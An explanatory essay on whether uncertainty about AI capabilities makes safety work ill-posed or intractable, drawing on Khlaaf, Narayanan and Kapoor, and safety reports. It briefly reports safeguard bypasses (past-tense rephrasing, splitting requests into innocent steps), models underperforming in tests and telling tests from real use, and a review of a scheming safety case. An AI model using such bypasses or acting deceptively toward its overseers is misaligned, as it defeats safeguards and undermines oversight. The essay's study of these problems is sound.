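# Does uncertainty about what AI can do make safety work intractable?

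## What is the argument from uncertain capability?

The argument from uncertain capability is an objection to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. Proponents argue that reducing AI's risks is not a well-defined task because nobody can define what AI can do and its uses change quickly. Some conclude that the work is premature, and others that it cannot succeed. The objection applies both to systems already in use and to those not yet built, though it is much stronger for one than the other.

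People can use the same large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to requests, for very different tasks. A shop owner uses it to draft marketing emails, a patient asks it whether two medicines are safe together, and a software company connects it to a web browser so that it can book travel and fill in forms. The developer released the model without one intended use and did not list these uses in advance, whereas the designer of a lift knows the load, the height of the shaft and roughly what the passengers will do. Such a model is called general-purpose. Under the definition in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a general-purpose system can perform many different tasks, and its developer need not have deliberately trained it for each one. Almost a billion people now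 use general-purpose AI, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Capability, use and risk

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The model in the example could explain drug interactions before any patient asked. An application is a particular use, such as advising on drug doses. The context of use includes the users, tasks, tools, surroundings and oversight, so the same application has a different context when a pharmacist checks every answer than when a patient uses it alone at home. What a system can do also depends heavily on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and software that people place around the model. For example, the model could not book travel without the browser.

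A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. Suppose the model gets a figure wrong in one answer in a thousand. It will then give about ten wrong prices in ten thousand marketing emails, and about ten wrong doses in ten thousand answers about medicines. The error rate is the same, but the risk is greater with medicines because a wrong dose can kill someone. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, draw a similar contrast between healthcare, where accuracy is critical, and creative writing, where it is not.

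### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Mitigating the risks of AI requires a specified system and a specified use.
2. AI's capabilities are undefined, and its applications change quickly.
3. So mitigating the risks of AI is an ill-posed task, one whose statement is too incomplete to have a definite solution.
4. So AI safety work is intractable.

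The premise about specification must hold for every kind of mitigation. If it holds only for some, such as deciding what error rate is acceptable in dose advice, then only those parts of safety work are ill-posed. "Specified" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. A complete specification would name every user, tool and request, and hardly any technology has one, since people put even simple tools to unplanned uses, such as opening paint tins with screwdrivers. A partial specification is often easy to give, for example "a model that members of the public can reach over the internet and that can run code". The argument rests on the assumption that an engineer can design little or no protection from such a description, which is an empirical question.

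"Undefined" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no complete list of a model's capabilities exists, which is true, or that nobody can find out how well the model does a given task, which is a much stronger claim and often false. Even if a developer leaves the model's use open, a hospital that installs it to summarise discharge letters defines that use, at least for its own staff. The premise therefore describes a newly released model better than a system in use at a particular place.

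Rapid change undermines safety work only when applications change faster than anyone can assess them, and in ways that alter the hazards. A shop that switches from generating marketing emails to generating birthday greetings faces almost the same hazards. Letting the model send the emails itself barely changes the application but does change the hazards, because no one reads the text before it goes out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports both points. A task that is unfamiliar to a user can still closely resemble the training material, while new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system accomplishes, so tests of one configuration may not apply to another. The paper concludes that evaluation must follow the actual deployment, which is a reason to repeat assessments rather than abandon them.

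### Hard, ill-posed and intractable tasks

The last step of the argument goes from "ill-posed" to "intractable". These words describe different problems, and neither means "hard", but the step looks small because in ordinary speech both mean something like "hopeless".

A hard task requires much skill or effort, but people know what would count as finishing it. A jigsaw puzzle of five thousand pieces, half of them blue sky, is hard, but someone who works on it every evening places a few more pieces each time.

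A task is ill-posed if it is stated so incompletely that it has no solution, has more than one, or has one that changes greatly with small changes in the assumptions. "Pack me a suitcase" is ill-posed if the speaker leaves out the destination, the season and the length of the trip. Many different suitcases would be right, and one more word of instruction can mean packing snow boots instead of sandals. A sensible packer can still put in the toothbrush and passport at once and ask about the rest.

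Tractability is how much one can expect an additional unit of work to reduce a problem, and a task is intractable when that amount is close to zero. Guessing a stranger's random twenty-character password by hand is a well-defined task with exactly one right answer, but it is intractable because a year of guessing leaves someone practically no closer to the answer than the first day did.

So a task can be well-posed but intractable, like the password, or ill-posed but tractable, like the suitcase. Getting from ill-posed to intractable requires two further claims, neither of which follows from the premises: that nobody can finish specifying the task with reasonable effort, and that no useful work is possible until somebody does.

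Current practice gives some reason to doubt both. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that no organisation can test a model for every possible capability, so organisations give priority to those most likely to lead to harm. This makes the task finite, but a danger that nobody thought to list goes untested.

A defender of the argument can fairly object that the suitcase example makes the problem look too easy, because the packer can call the traveller and ask where they are going. The developer of a public model has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom don't know what they will use it for and a few of whom would lie about it. This is a good reason to expect that generic safety work, like packing a toothbrush and passport for any trip, won't be a full answer, but it doesn't show that such work is worthless.

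### What exactly is uncertain?

"Nobody knows what AI can do" can mean three different things, and much of the argument's apparent strength comes from treating them as one claim.

Uncertain capability may mean that nobody knows what future systems will do. Those systems do not exist yet, and experts do get surprised. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, added a note to the 2025 edition because OpenAI had shared results from a new model, o3, after the writing ended in December 2024. The model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Some capabilities, which researchers call emergent, arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

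Uncertainty about capability may mean that nobody knows everything a present system can do. Any set of tests covers only a sample of the possible requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training. Models also sometimes perform below their real ability in tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for very capable AI, raises the possibility that a model that learns from the material in a request, with enough computing power at the time of use, might change its capabilities and tendencies drastically and so undo the effect of safety training. Still, the model exists and people can run it, so further testing can reduce this uncertainty.

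Uncertainty about what AI can do may also mean that nobody knows what people will use a system for. Testing the model in a laboratory cannot resolve this, because the answer depends on what shops, patients and criminals do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between invention, the development of new methods that improve what AI can do; innovation, the development of products and applications; and adoption, the decision by a person or firm to use the technology. A company can build a new product on an unchanged model, and a product can go unused for years. Developers can reduce uncertainty about use by watching how customers behave, asking them, or limiting what they may do through contracts and technical controls.

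One kind of uncertainty can be large while another is small. A hospital may know exactly what it wants from a model but have little idea how well the model will do it. A developer that has carefully measured how well its model writes malicious code may still not know who will ask for it. Evidence of one kind of uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of another. Bengio's surprise at o3 is a reason for humility about the models of the coming years, but not for distrusting a test of dose advice on a model that stays unchanged, with the same scaffold, in the same clinic. A critic therefore can't show that nobody can make today's medical chatbot safer by citing the unpredictability of future systems.

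### The reply, and who holds what

The counterargument is that some failures and dangerous capabilities recur across applications, and people can study them without specifying an application. A model that makes up facts will give a shop the wrong price, a patient the wrong information about a drug interaction and a travel agent a flight that does not exist. Dangerous capabilities also recur across uses. In one competition mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That figure is informative whether a bank's security team or a thief uses the agent next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends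 on it. A repair to the shared model may reach many of those applications too.

According to this reply, capabilities have no closed list and applications change, but some mitigation doesn't require a specified use. Its weak point is severity. An engineer who cuts the model's error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand helps both the shop and the patient, but someone still has to look at the clinic to decide whether one wrong dose in ten thousand is acceptable.

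Some critics of AI safety work object to its timing. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared work on the safety of human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars, though he allowed that scoping out the possibilities was fine. Among machine-learning researchers, Andrew Ng has called the future too uncertain for such concerns, and Yann LeCun has drawn a comparison with turbojets. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that it may be possible to prepare for something even if it is hard to predict.

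Researchers who favour general methods disagree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on techniques that its authors expect to carry over from one capability to another, though the details vary. Risk assessors are more guarded. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) concedes that the safe operating limits of a general-purpose system are "far from intuitive" and that no current method can guarantee safety, but still calls for more structured assessment.

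The critics who come closest to the argument's premises are safety specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that safety depends on how people use a model and is not a property of the model itself. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on system safety, a discipline that manages hazards across machines, people and organisations together, and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Khlaaf calls the evaluation of general models "intractable" when they lack a defined range of operation. Dobbe and Khlaaf nevertheless want more safety work, organised around whole systems. Khlaaf also wants it organised around a written description of the conditions in which each system is meant to work.

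## Does the lack of a defined use make safety assessment ill-posed?

The term "ill-posed" comes from mathematics, where a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and is stable, meaning that it varies continuously with the data. Mathematicians usually credit these conditions to Jacques Hadamard. However, Benning and Burger (2018), in *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems*, point out that Hadamard did not clearly formulate the stability condition, which seems to have gained equal standing only later.

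An ambitious safety demand can take a similar form, requiring the assessor to show that the risk *R*(*c*) is no greater than a limit *L* for every context *c* in a set *C*. Equivalently, the largest risk in the set must be no greater than *L*. For a lift, *C* might be all journeys in one building with up to eight passengers. For a newly released general-purpose model, nobody has said what *C* contains.

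### Existence, uniqueness and stability

Whether a solution exists depends on what *C* contains. If *C* contains only marketing emails that an employee reads before sending, an assessor may well be able to show that harm stays below the limit. If *C* contains everything anyone could do with the model, it includes a patient taking whatever dose the model gives without asking a pharmacist. A model that gets one dose in a thousand wrong would exceed any sensible limit, so nobody could show that it meets the limit. Until *C* is specified, the assessor can't tell which case applies.

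Uniqueness fails because two assessors can assume different uses. One assumes the model will be used in shops and passes it, the other assumes it will be used in clinics and fails it, and neither has made a mistake. Engineers can't work with opposite verdicts on the same model, though they routinely handle problems that have several acceptable designs. A clinic, for example, could keep harm below its limit by having a pharmacist check every answer or by blocking questions about doses, and it would choose between them on cost and convenience.

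To see the problem with stability, suppose that the risk on a common scale is 1 for marketing emails, 2 for birthday greetings and 400 for unsupervised dose advice, and that the limit is 10. If the set contains only emails and greetings, the largest risk is 2 and the model passes. Adding dose advice raises the largest risk to 400 and the model fails, even if only one customer in a million asks about a dose.

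The jump comes from the word "every". If the assessor had to limit the average risk over all requests instead, moving 0.01% of the traffic from emails to dose advice would raise the average by only about 0.04. Small shifts in traffic change the average only slightly as long as harm in any one context has an upper limit, but a low average can still include a few deaths among millions of harmless emails.

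The critics are therefore right that this demand is ill-posed when *C* is unspecified. That does not settle whether the work is hopeless, and mathematicians once had a similar dispute. Hadamard held that ill-posed problems made no sense, according to passages quoted in *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge* (2005), and his authority apparently slowed work on them from the 1920s to the 1950s. Many important problems in physics, engineering and geology turned out to be ill-posed.

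Medical imaging is a familiar case. A scanner takes measurements outside the body, and a computer must work out what is inside, but small measurement errors can produce large errors in the picture. Mathematicians deal with this by regularisation, which means replacing the ill-posed problem with a well-posed one that approximates it. Benning and Burger trace the approach to the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, who restricted the search to a limited set of candidate solutions. In its best-known form, the computer looks for the picture *u* that minimises

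½‖*Ku* − *f*‖² + (α/2)‖*u*‖²

where *f* stands for the measurements and *K* for the process that turns a picture into measurements. The first term is large when the picture disagrees with the measurements, and the second is large when the picture has extreme values. The number α sets how much the second term counts. The preference for moderate pictures is extra information that the mathematician brings to the problem, and it makes the answer stable.

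Specifying which contexts belong in *C* helps a safety assessment in much the same way that regularisation helps with an ill-posed problem, and it has a similar drawback. When the data are noisy, one popular method of regularisation produces images with flat patches, even if the true image has none. Similarly, an assessor who restricts the contexts can get a clear result that reflects the restriction more than the system.

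### Why Khlaaf calls the task intractable

Khlaaf argues that a general model without operating limits has too many applications to assess, each with its own risks. She says most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it will work. She compares general models with automated driving systems, which may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets or in a storm. A carmaker can write those conditions down. When she published her paper in March 2023, she thought nobody had done the equivalent for general models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion.

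Her categories suggest how large the task is. She lists 17 application domains, such as law, conservation and human health, and eight top-level roles for the people involved, including the end user, the person the data describe and the worker who labels training data. She also lists six top-level "vectors", the parts of a system through which a hazard can arise or spread, such as the training data or the user interface. Taking one of each gives 17 × 8 × 6 = 816 combinations. Adding one of her 19 protected characteristics, such as age or disability, and one of her seven kinds of asset brings the total to 108,528.

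These figures are rough, and could be too high or too low. Many combinations are of no interest, and the same hazard appears in many of them. But the single entry "human health" covers dose advice, discharge letters and photographs of moles, which no assessor could sensibly treat as one use.

The number of assessments alone doesn't make the task intractable either. If each of the 816 assessments cost a hypothetical $100,000, the total would be about $82 million. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The greater obstacle is that the list of uses is never complete, because customers keep finding ones the assessor didn't know about.

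Khlaaf also explains why engineers can't simply borrow the methods that work for hardware. Hardware components fail at random, for example when radiation damages a circuit, and engineers can calculate the average time between failures once they have recorded many of them. In failure modes and effects analysis, a standard hardware method, engineers work out how each part of a machine can fail and what happens next. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes the design. Her example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same time.

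A backup helps most when it fails independently of the original. If a pump fails on one day in a thousand and a second pump fails independently at the same rate, both will be out of action on about one day in a million. But if a language model has learned that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe, a second copy of the model won't catch the error, because it has learned the same thing.

Software engineers address systematic failures by using more rigorous methods of design and checking as the stakes rise. These include formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Khlaaf argues that many of these methods don't carry over to machine learning, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. The rule about the two medicines isn't written in any line of code, so nobody can find and correct it there.

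This part of her case applies even when a model has a defined use. A company that sold a model only for dose advice would still be unable to check it like a pump or an ordinary program. Systematic failures make AI hard to assess, but the assessment of a general model is ill-posed because its operating limits are missing.

She illustrates those limits with a comparison to aviation. Before a new type of aircraft may fly commercially, the authorities certify its design against specific airworthiness requirements. They have no standard procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle that might turn out to be a plane, a boat or a bus. She argues that it would be unproductive to assume that assessors must first work out how to evaluate a general model for all conceivable tasks.

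The comparison with aircraft certification is a good argument for starting with particular cases, but it is imperfect. An airline can carry tourists or surgeons under the same certificate, because the purpose of a trip hardly affects whether the plane is safe. But the harm from a language model can depend mostly on what someone uses it for. Aviation authorities also certify engines separately, which is closer to assessing a model before anyone has chosen its use.

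### One assessment per application

Khlaaf proposes that anyone deploying an AI system should first define its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where these conditions include roads and weather. Her version covers the application, the people involved, the vectors, the protected characteristics and the assets. A general model used in many domains needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same risk can have different sources and consequences in each.

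The assessor first chooses the application domain and the level at which to examine the system, such as its design or its day-to-day operation. Choosing the domain cuts the 816 combinations to 48. The assessor then goes through the remaining categories, including those that don't look risky, and lists the hazards that arise when they interact. The team rates each hazard for severity and probability, chooses safeguards, and rates the hazards again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains.

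One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies photographs of skin as cancerous or benign. The hazard is that the training photographs do not properly represent some groups of people, so the program may classify a cancer as benign when the patient's skin is not white. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. Severity runs from 1, which includes death, to 4, which covers minor injuries and errors with no lasting harm. Probability runs from A, "frequent", to E, "improbable".

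Her template leaves the safeguards blank, but a clinic might fill them in. Suppose it sees 2,000 dark-skinned patients a year, 20 of them have skin cancer, and the program misses eight. The clinic has a dermatologist examine every dark-skinned patient the program clears, and the dermatologist finds six of the eight. A missed cancer is as serious as before, so the severity stays at 2, but the number missed falls from eight to two, which may be enough to move the probability from B to C. The clinic must then decide whether it can accept two missed cancers a year or needs a program trained on better photographs. It could also exclude dark-skinned patients from the declared use, which would remove the hazard from the form but leave those patients without the service.

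Assessors can disagree even when the use is declared. A missed skin cancer can kill, so another assessor could reasonably rate the severity 1 instead of 2. Khlaaf regards estimating the probabilities as an open research problem and doesn't offer a method. In another of her examples, the rating "occasional" covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in ten, so estimates that differ almost a hundredfold can get the same rating. Assessors with an operational design domain at least know which question they are answering, even if their answer is rough.

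They can also begin with a much looser description than "a skin-cancer program in this clinic". *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes a hazard analysis at OpenAI for Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. OpenAI offered Codex through an API, which let outside software send requests to the model. The analysts knew that customers would ask for code, but not what the code would be for.

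The analysts first measured what Codex could do, because the hazards of machine learning are often poorly understood. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It did badly at concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once. The analysts then assessed risks by probability and severity, considering whether the harm would fall mainly on one group of people, and proposed safeguards.

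So a partial description was enough to find hazards and suggest ways of reducing them, but not enough for a full assessment. Khlaaf herself later wrote that the 2022 framework left it unclear how to carry out such an analysis across many applications, and that its list of hazard sources was too general for a systematic search.

### What 3,000 tests can show

A large random sample of requests can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate for its current traffic, even if nobody has defined the use. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from that traffic, all of it shop emails and product descriptions, and the model handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 3,000, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, and smaller for any higher failure rate. The tester can therefore say with 95%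 confidence that the failure rate on this traffic is no higher than about 0.1%.

This statement covers only the uses in the sample. The model may get the same kind of question wrong every time, and the chance comes from which requests the tester happens to draw. The failure rate therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model.

Now suppose that patients discover the model and questions about medicines grow to 5% of the traffic. The tests contain no information about such questions, so a guarantee has to allow for the possibility that the model gets all of them wrong:

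0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

The guaranteed bound on the failure rate is now about fifty times as high, although the model hasn't changed. The actual failure rate could be much lower. For example, if the model fails on 1% of the medical questions, the overall failure rate will be at most about 0.15%, provided the original bound holds.

A tester could narrow the gap in an afternoon, but only after learning that patients now use the system. Sixty medical questions without a failure would put the failure rate for such questions below about 5%, again with 95% confidence, and lower the overall bound to less than 0.35%. (Either bound could be wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 90% rather than 95%.) These sixty questions would remove most of the uncertainty that the new use created.

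A model may behave differently under a condition that is common in use but so rare in testing that testers are unlikely to meet it. Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that testers who see only such a model's answers can't reliably estimate its risk in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so even a test that resembles real requests may not show how a model will behave later.

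### Being safe and being shown to be safe

David Manheim, who writes about AI safety and policy, goes further and concludes that verifying a model's safety without a standard is "meaningless". He also concludes that a model released without a clear statement of what people can safely use it for is unsafe. Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its requirements, so they need the requirements first. A manufacturer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature and length of time, and a tester can then check whether it passes. Language models have no comparable specification. Testers can try to provoke known failures, but they have no agreed standard for a pass.

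One critic who shares most of Manheim's intuitions responds with the same example of a metal rod. Suppose the rod is part of a car and meets the relevant safety standard. If nobody had ever written that standard, an identical car with an identical rod would be exactly as safe. It would be foolish to build a car with a rod that nobody had checked against anything, but certification doesn't change the rod's strength, and a rod that passes may still snap if the standard sets the load too low. Manheim replied that his main concern was how confidently people claim that models are safe.

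The exchange separates being safe from being shown to be safe, although people often use "safe" for both. The first depends on what a system does in its surroundings, and the second on evidence judged against a standard. Without a specified set of contexts, nobody can complete the demonstration, but the system may still be safe or dangerous in any particular place, and people can still make it safer. For example, a carpenter can fit a guard to a saw and prevent injuries without first writing a standard for saws.

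Manheim's complaint still matters to anyone who has to make a decision. A hospital manager choosing a model must rely on the evidence, and without testing can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. But "meaningless" is too strong. A tester who finds that a model gives poisoning instructions to anyone who asks has learned something important, because almost any reasonable specification would forbid giving them.

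A useful specification has to name the harms to avoid as well as the job to do. Khlaaf stresses that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers intended. Her example is an automated car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do so every time and still force other drivers to brake hard. She therefore adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

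Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, proposes splitting the assessment so that part of it can begin before anyone has chosen a use. Testers first examine the model alone and rate each dangerous behaviour by how harmful it is and how hard it is to provoke. Pinacho-Davidson calls this combined rating "severity". A dangerous answer in an ordinary conversation ranks above one that takes elaborate manipulation, because users could come across it by accident. Testers then combine these ratings with the users, rules and known dangers of a particular application to estimate the risk there. A tendency to encourage emotional dependence, for instance, would matter far more in a companion app than in a tool that summarises invoices.

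The split matches the distinction between hazard and risk, and it gives testers a definite task even when the specification is unfinished. However, the ranking suits accidents better than attacks, because a determined criminal may spend a week on a manipulation that an ordinary user would never attempt.

### Harm from outside the declared use

Khlaaf's argument counts against trying to assess every use at once. It does not show that safety work is intractable, because she offers a practical alternative, which is to describe and assess one use at a time. This works best where somebody controls the use. A hospital, for example, can decide which staff have access to a model and which documents they may give it, and it can switch the model off.

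Criminals who use a model won't specify an operational design domain for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and systems that write working code also help people create malware. A bank that assesses a model as an assistant for its programmers has no reason to consider what a thief elsewhere might do with the same model. The developer could exclude crime from the model's defined uses, but it would still have to enforce the exclusion. A car can detect heavy rain and hand control back to the driver, whereas a model has to judge a user's purpose from text that the user may have written to mislead it. Users can sometimes get harmful answers by splitting a request into steps that look innocent.

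Enforcement is even harder with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall them, and users can run them unmonitored and remove the safeguards more easily, so an operational design domain for such a model is mostly advisory.

Honest users also go beyond a tool's declared use. A nurse using a tool for writing discharge letters may ask it about a dose because that is quicker than phoning the pharmacy. If the hospital assessed the tool only for writing letters, it has no estimate of the risk of a wrong answer about the dose.

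Some harms arise only when many applications fail together, and assessing each application separately could miss them. For example, twenty hospitals might each decide that they could cope with a day without their AI system by borrowing staff from the others. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but if all twenty rely on the same model and it fails everywhere on the same morning, none will have staff to lend.

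Assessors can partly repair the method by treating departure from the declared use as a hazard. Khlaaf's approach allows this, because she wants operational design domains to help assessors understand how a system can escape its limits, and she accepts that a security threat can be a type of hazard. The hospital could add an entry for staff who ask about doses, estimate from its records how often they do so, and install a filter that blocks such questions. To rate the severity, it would need to know how badly the model might answer questions it was never installed to answer. The hospital could test a few of these itself, but it can't find out what the same model would do for a skilled attacker. The developer is better placed to investigate that, and it needn't repeat all of the work for every hospital.

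## Is safety a property of the model or of its use?

Developers do much of their safety work on the model itself, testing it before release and training it to refuse harmful requests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what this work can achieve is limited. With a few exceptions, they say, a question about a model's safety makes no sense until someone specifies a context.

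### The phishing email

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a malicious page or attachment. Suppose the email tells an accountant that a project is due tonight and that she must click a link to see the latest file. Colleagues send each other such emails every day. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary work emails too. Better safety training wouldn't help, because the criminal doesn't need to get around the training to have an ordinary email written.

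Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain materials, keep cells alive and avoid infecting himself, and most of his questions would be about general laboratory work. Disinformation can also consist entirely of true sentences. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

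They limit the claim mainly to misuse, which for them includes students getting a model to do their homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and several other failures, and they accept that studying models makes sense when people might rely on bad medical or legal advice. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for copyrighted text that a model has memorised and for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse to make it.

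The version of the essay online in July 2026 keeps the thesis and marks one correction, which removes an exception to it. The essay originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as harmful in themselves, until a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. It can only refuse all intimate images, just as it could only refuse all emails. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many developers do block all intimate images and that this trade-off is worthwhile, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify.

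One of the four recommendations they draw from the argument is that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Another is that anyone who assesses the release of a model should estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of existing models and other technology. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added little risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk from intimate images made without consent. An AI agent has since done well in a competition to find vulnerabilities, so their judgement about those may well be out of date.

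The other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should give early warning of new things attackers can do, since someone can always misuse a model. They also want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that built the best possible hacking system around its own model might discover a danger it couldn't remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

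The phishing example is persuasive partly because the criminal asks the model for so little. If he has an agent build the fake login page, send the emails and collect the passwords, the agent has information about every step of the scheme. He can hide the scheme by splitting the work between separate sessions, but then he has to plan it and connect the pieces himself. A model therefore has the least information about misuse when it does only a small part of the job, which is also when it saves the criminal the least work.

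### Where to intervene

The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, repeated the essay's comparison of a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things when it announced the piece. A law teacher replied in the comments of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay appeared, that people have used planes and medicines to do terrible harm, but regulators still insist that both be safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use. The properties of the product matter, even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

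In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and law, that AI safety is "sometimes" a model property. He means that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and at other times by changing the system around it or the way people deploy it. For him, the choice depends on where in the deployment cycle the best intervention lies. He thinks judging this takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements excluding either kind of intervention are unhelpful.

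The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming and training models to refuse are not useless. But they start by presuming that defences against misuse belong outside the model, while O'Keefe wants to decide case by case.

For refusals, one can turn O'Keefe's test into a simple calculation. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Refusing a malicious request prevents an average harm *H*, and refusing an honest one costs the sender a value *V*. If the model can't tell the senders apart, refusing all of them is worthwhile when

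*pH* > (1 − *p*)*V*

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in a thousand requests for an urgent work email comes from a criminal, that refusing a criminal prevents $100 of harm, and that refusing an honest user wastes $1 of their time. On average, refusing would prevent 10 cents of harm per request and waste almost $1 of time, so the model should write the email. For intimate images, suppose that one request in twenty is abusive, that refusing it prevents $2,000 of harm, and that refusing an honest user still wastes $1 of time. Refusing would then prevent an average of $100 of harm per request and waste 95 cents of time, so the model should refuse. For child sexual abuse material, refusing takes nothing of value from honest users, so the model should always refuse.

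*H* includes only the harm that the refusal prevents. If the criminal can write the email himself in ten minutes, *H* is small, which is why it is useful to estimate marginal risk. A developer can also do better than treating everyone alike. Some criminals say what they want the email for, and a model that refuses only those requests turns away few honest users.

### One model in two clinics

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the dependence on context more precise. "Alignment" here means roughly that a system behaves as people want it to. The paper, from the University of Oxford, describes the behaviour *B* of a deployed system as

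*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, *S* is the scaffold, and *C* is the rest of the context of use.

The paper describes two hypothetical clinical systems built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as it stands. The second points out what patient information is missing and withholds a recommendation until the user provides it.

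Both systems use the same model, so any test of the model alone gives the same result for both. But the systems behave differently, so no rule that predicts behaviour from that result can be right about both. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data would look the same for two different values of it. *B* is non-identifiable from *M* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

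The argument is valid, but it shows only that tests of a model can't settle how every system built on it will behave. Those tests can still be strong evidence. If a model gives the wrong dose for children under fifty different scaffolds, a clinic has good reason not to use it for children, even though a fifty-first scaffold might fix the problem. *S* and *C* alone don't identify *B* either, because two clinics with the same software, staff and patients but different models will often get different answers. On this account, safety is a property of the whole combination, including the model.

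The same gap appears in work on more severe risks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's safety case for a model, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue goals covertly against its developers' wishes. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the argument was only the language model or also included its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They inferred that DeepMind's employees might use it, but the company hadn't fully specified which teams would use it, for what purposes and under what oversight. These omissions could change the conclusion. For example, giving a file for notes to a model that forgets everything between sessions may let it carry out a week-long plan that it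 might not otherwise manage.

Whether safety depends more on the model or on how it is used can be tested. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares models on multiple-choice radiology questions, under conditions such as answering unaided or with written evidence. The condition explained more of the variation in accuracy, high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence than the model family did. However, one condition supplied evidence written by someone who knew the correct answer, which no clinic could arrange for a real patient. The result also depends on which models and conditions were included, since adding a very weak model would have made the choice of model look more important.

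### What the Oxford studies measured

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what existing tests measure. They audited 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, on eight dimensions:

- clarifying vague requests
- letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer
- helping the user check the answer
- remembering earlier parts of the conversation
- maintaining a shared understanding
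- sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings
- adapting to the particular user
- reflecting real workflows and oversight

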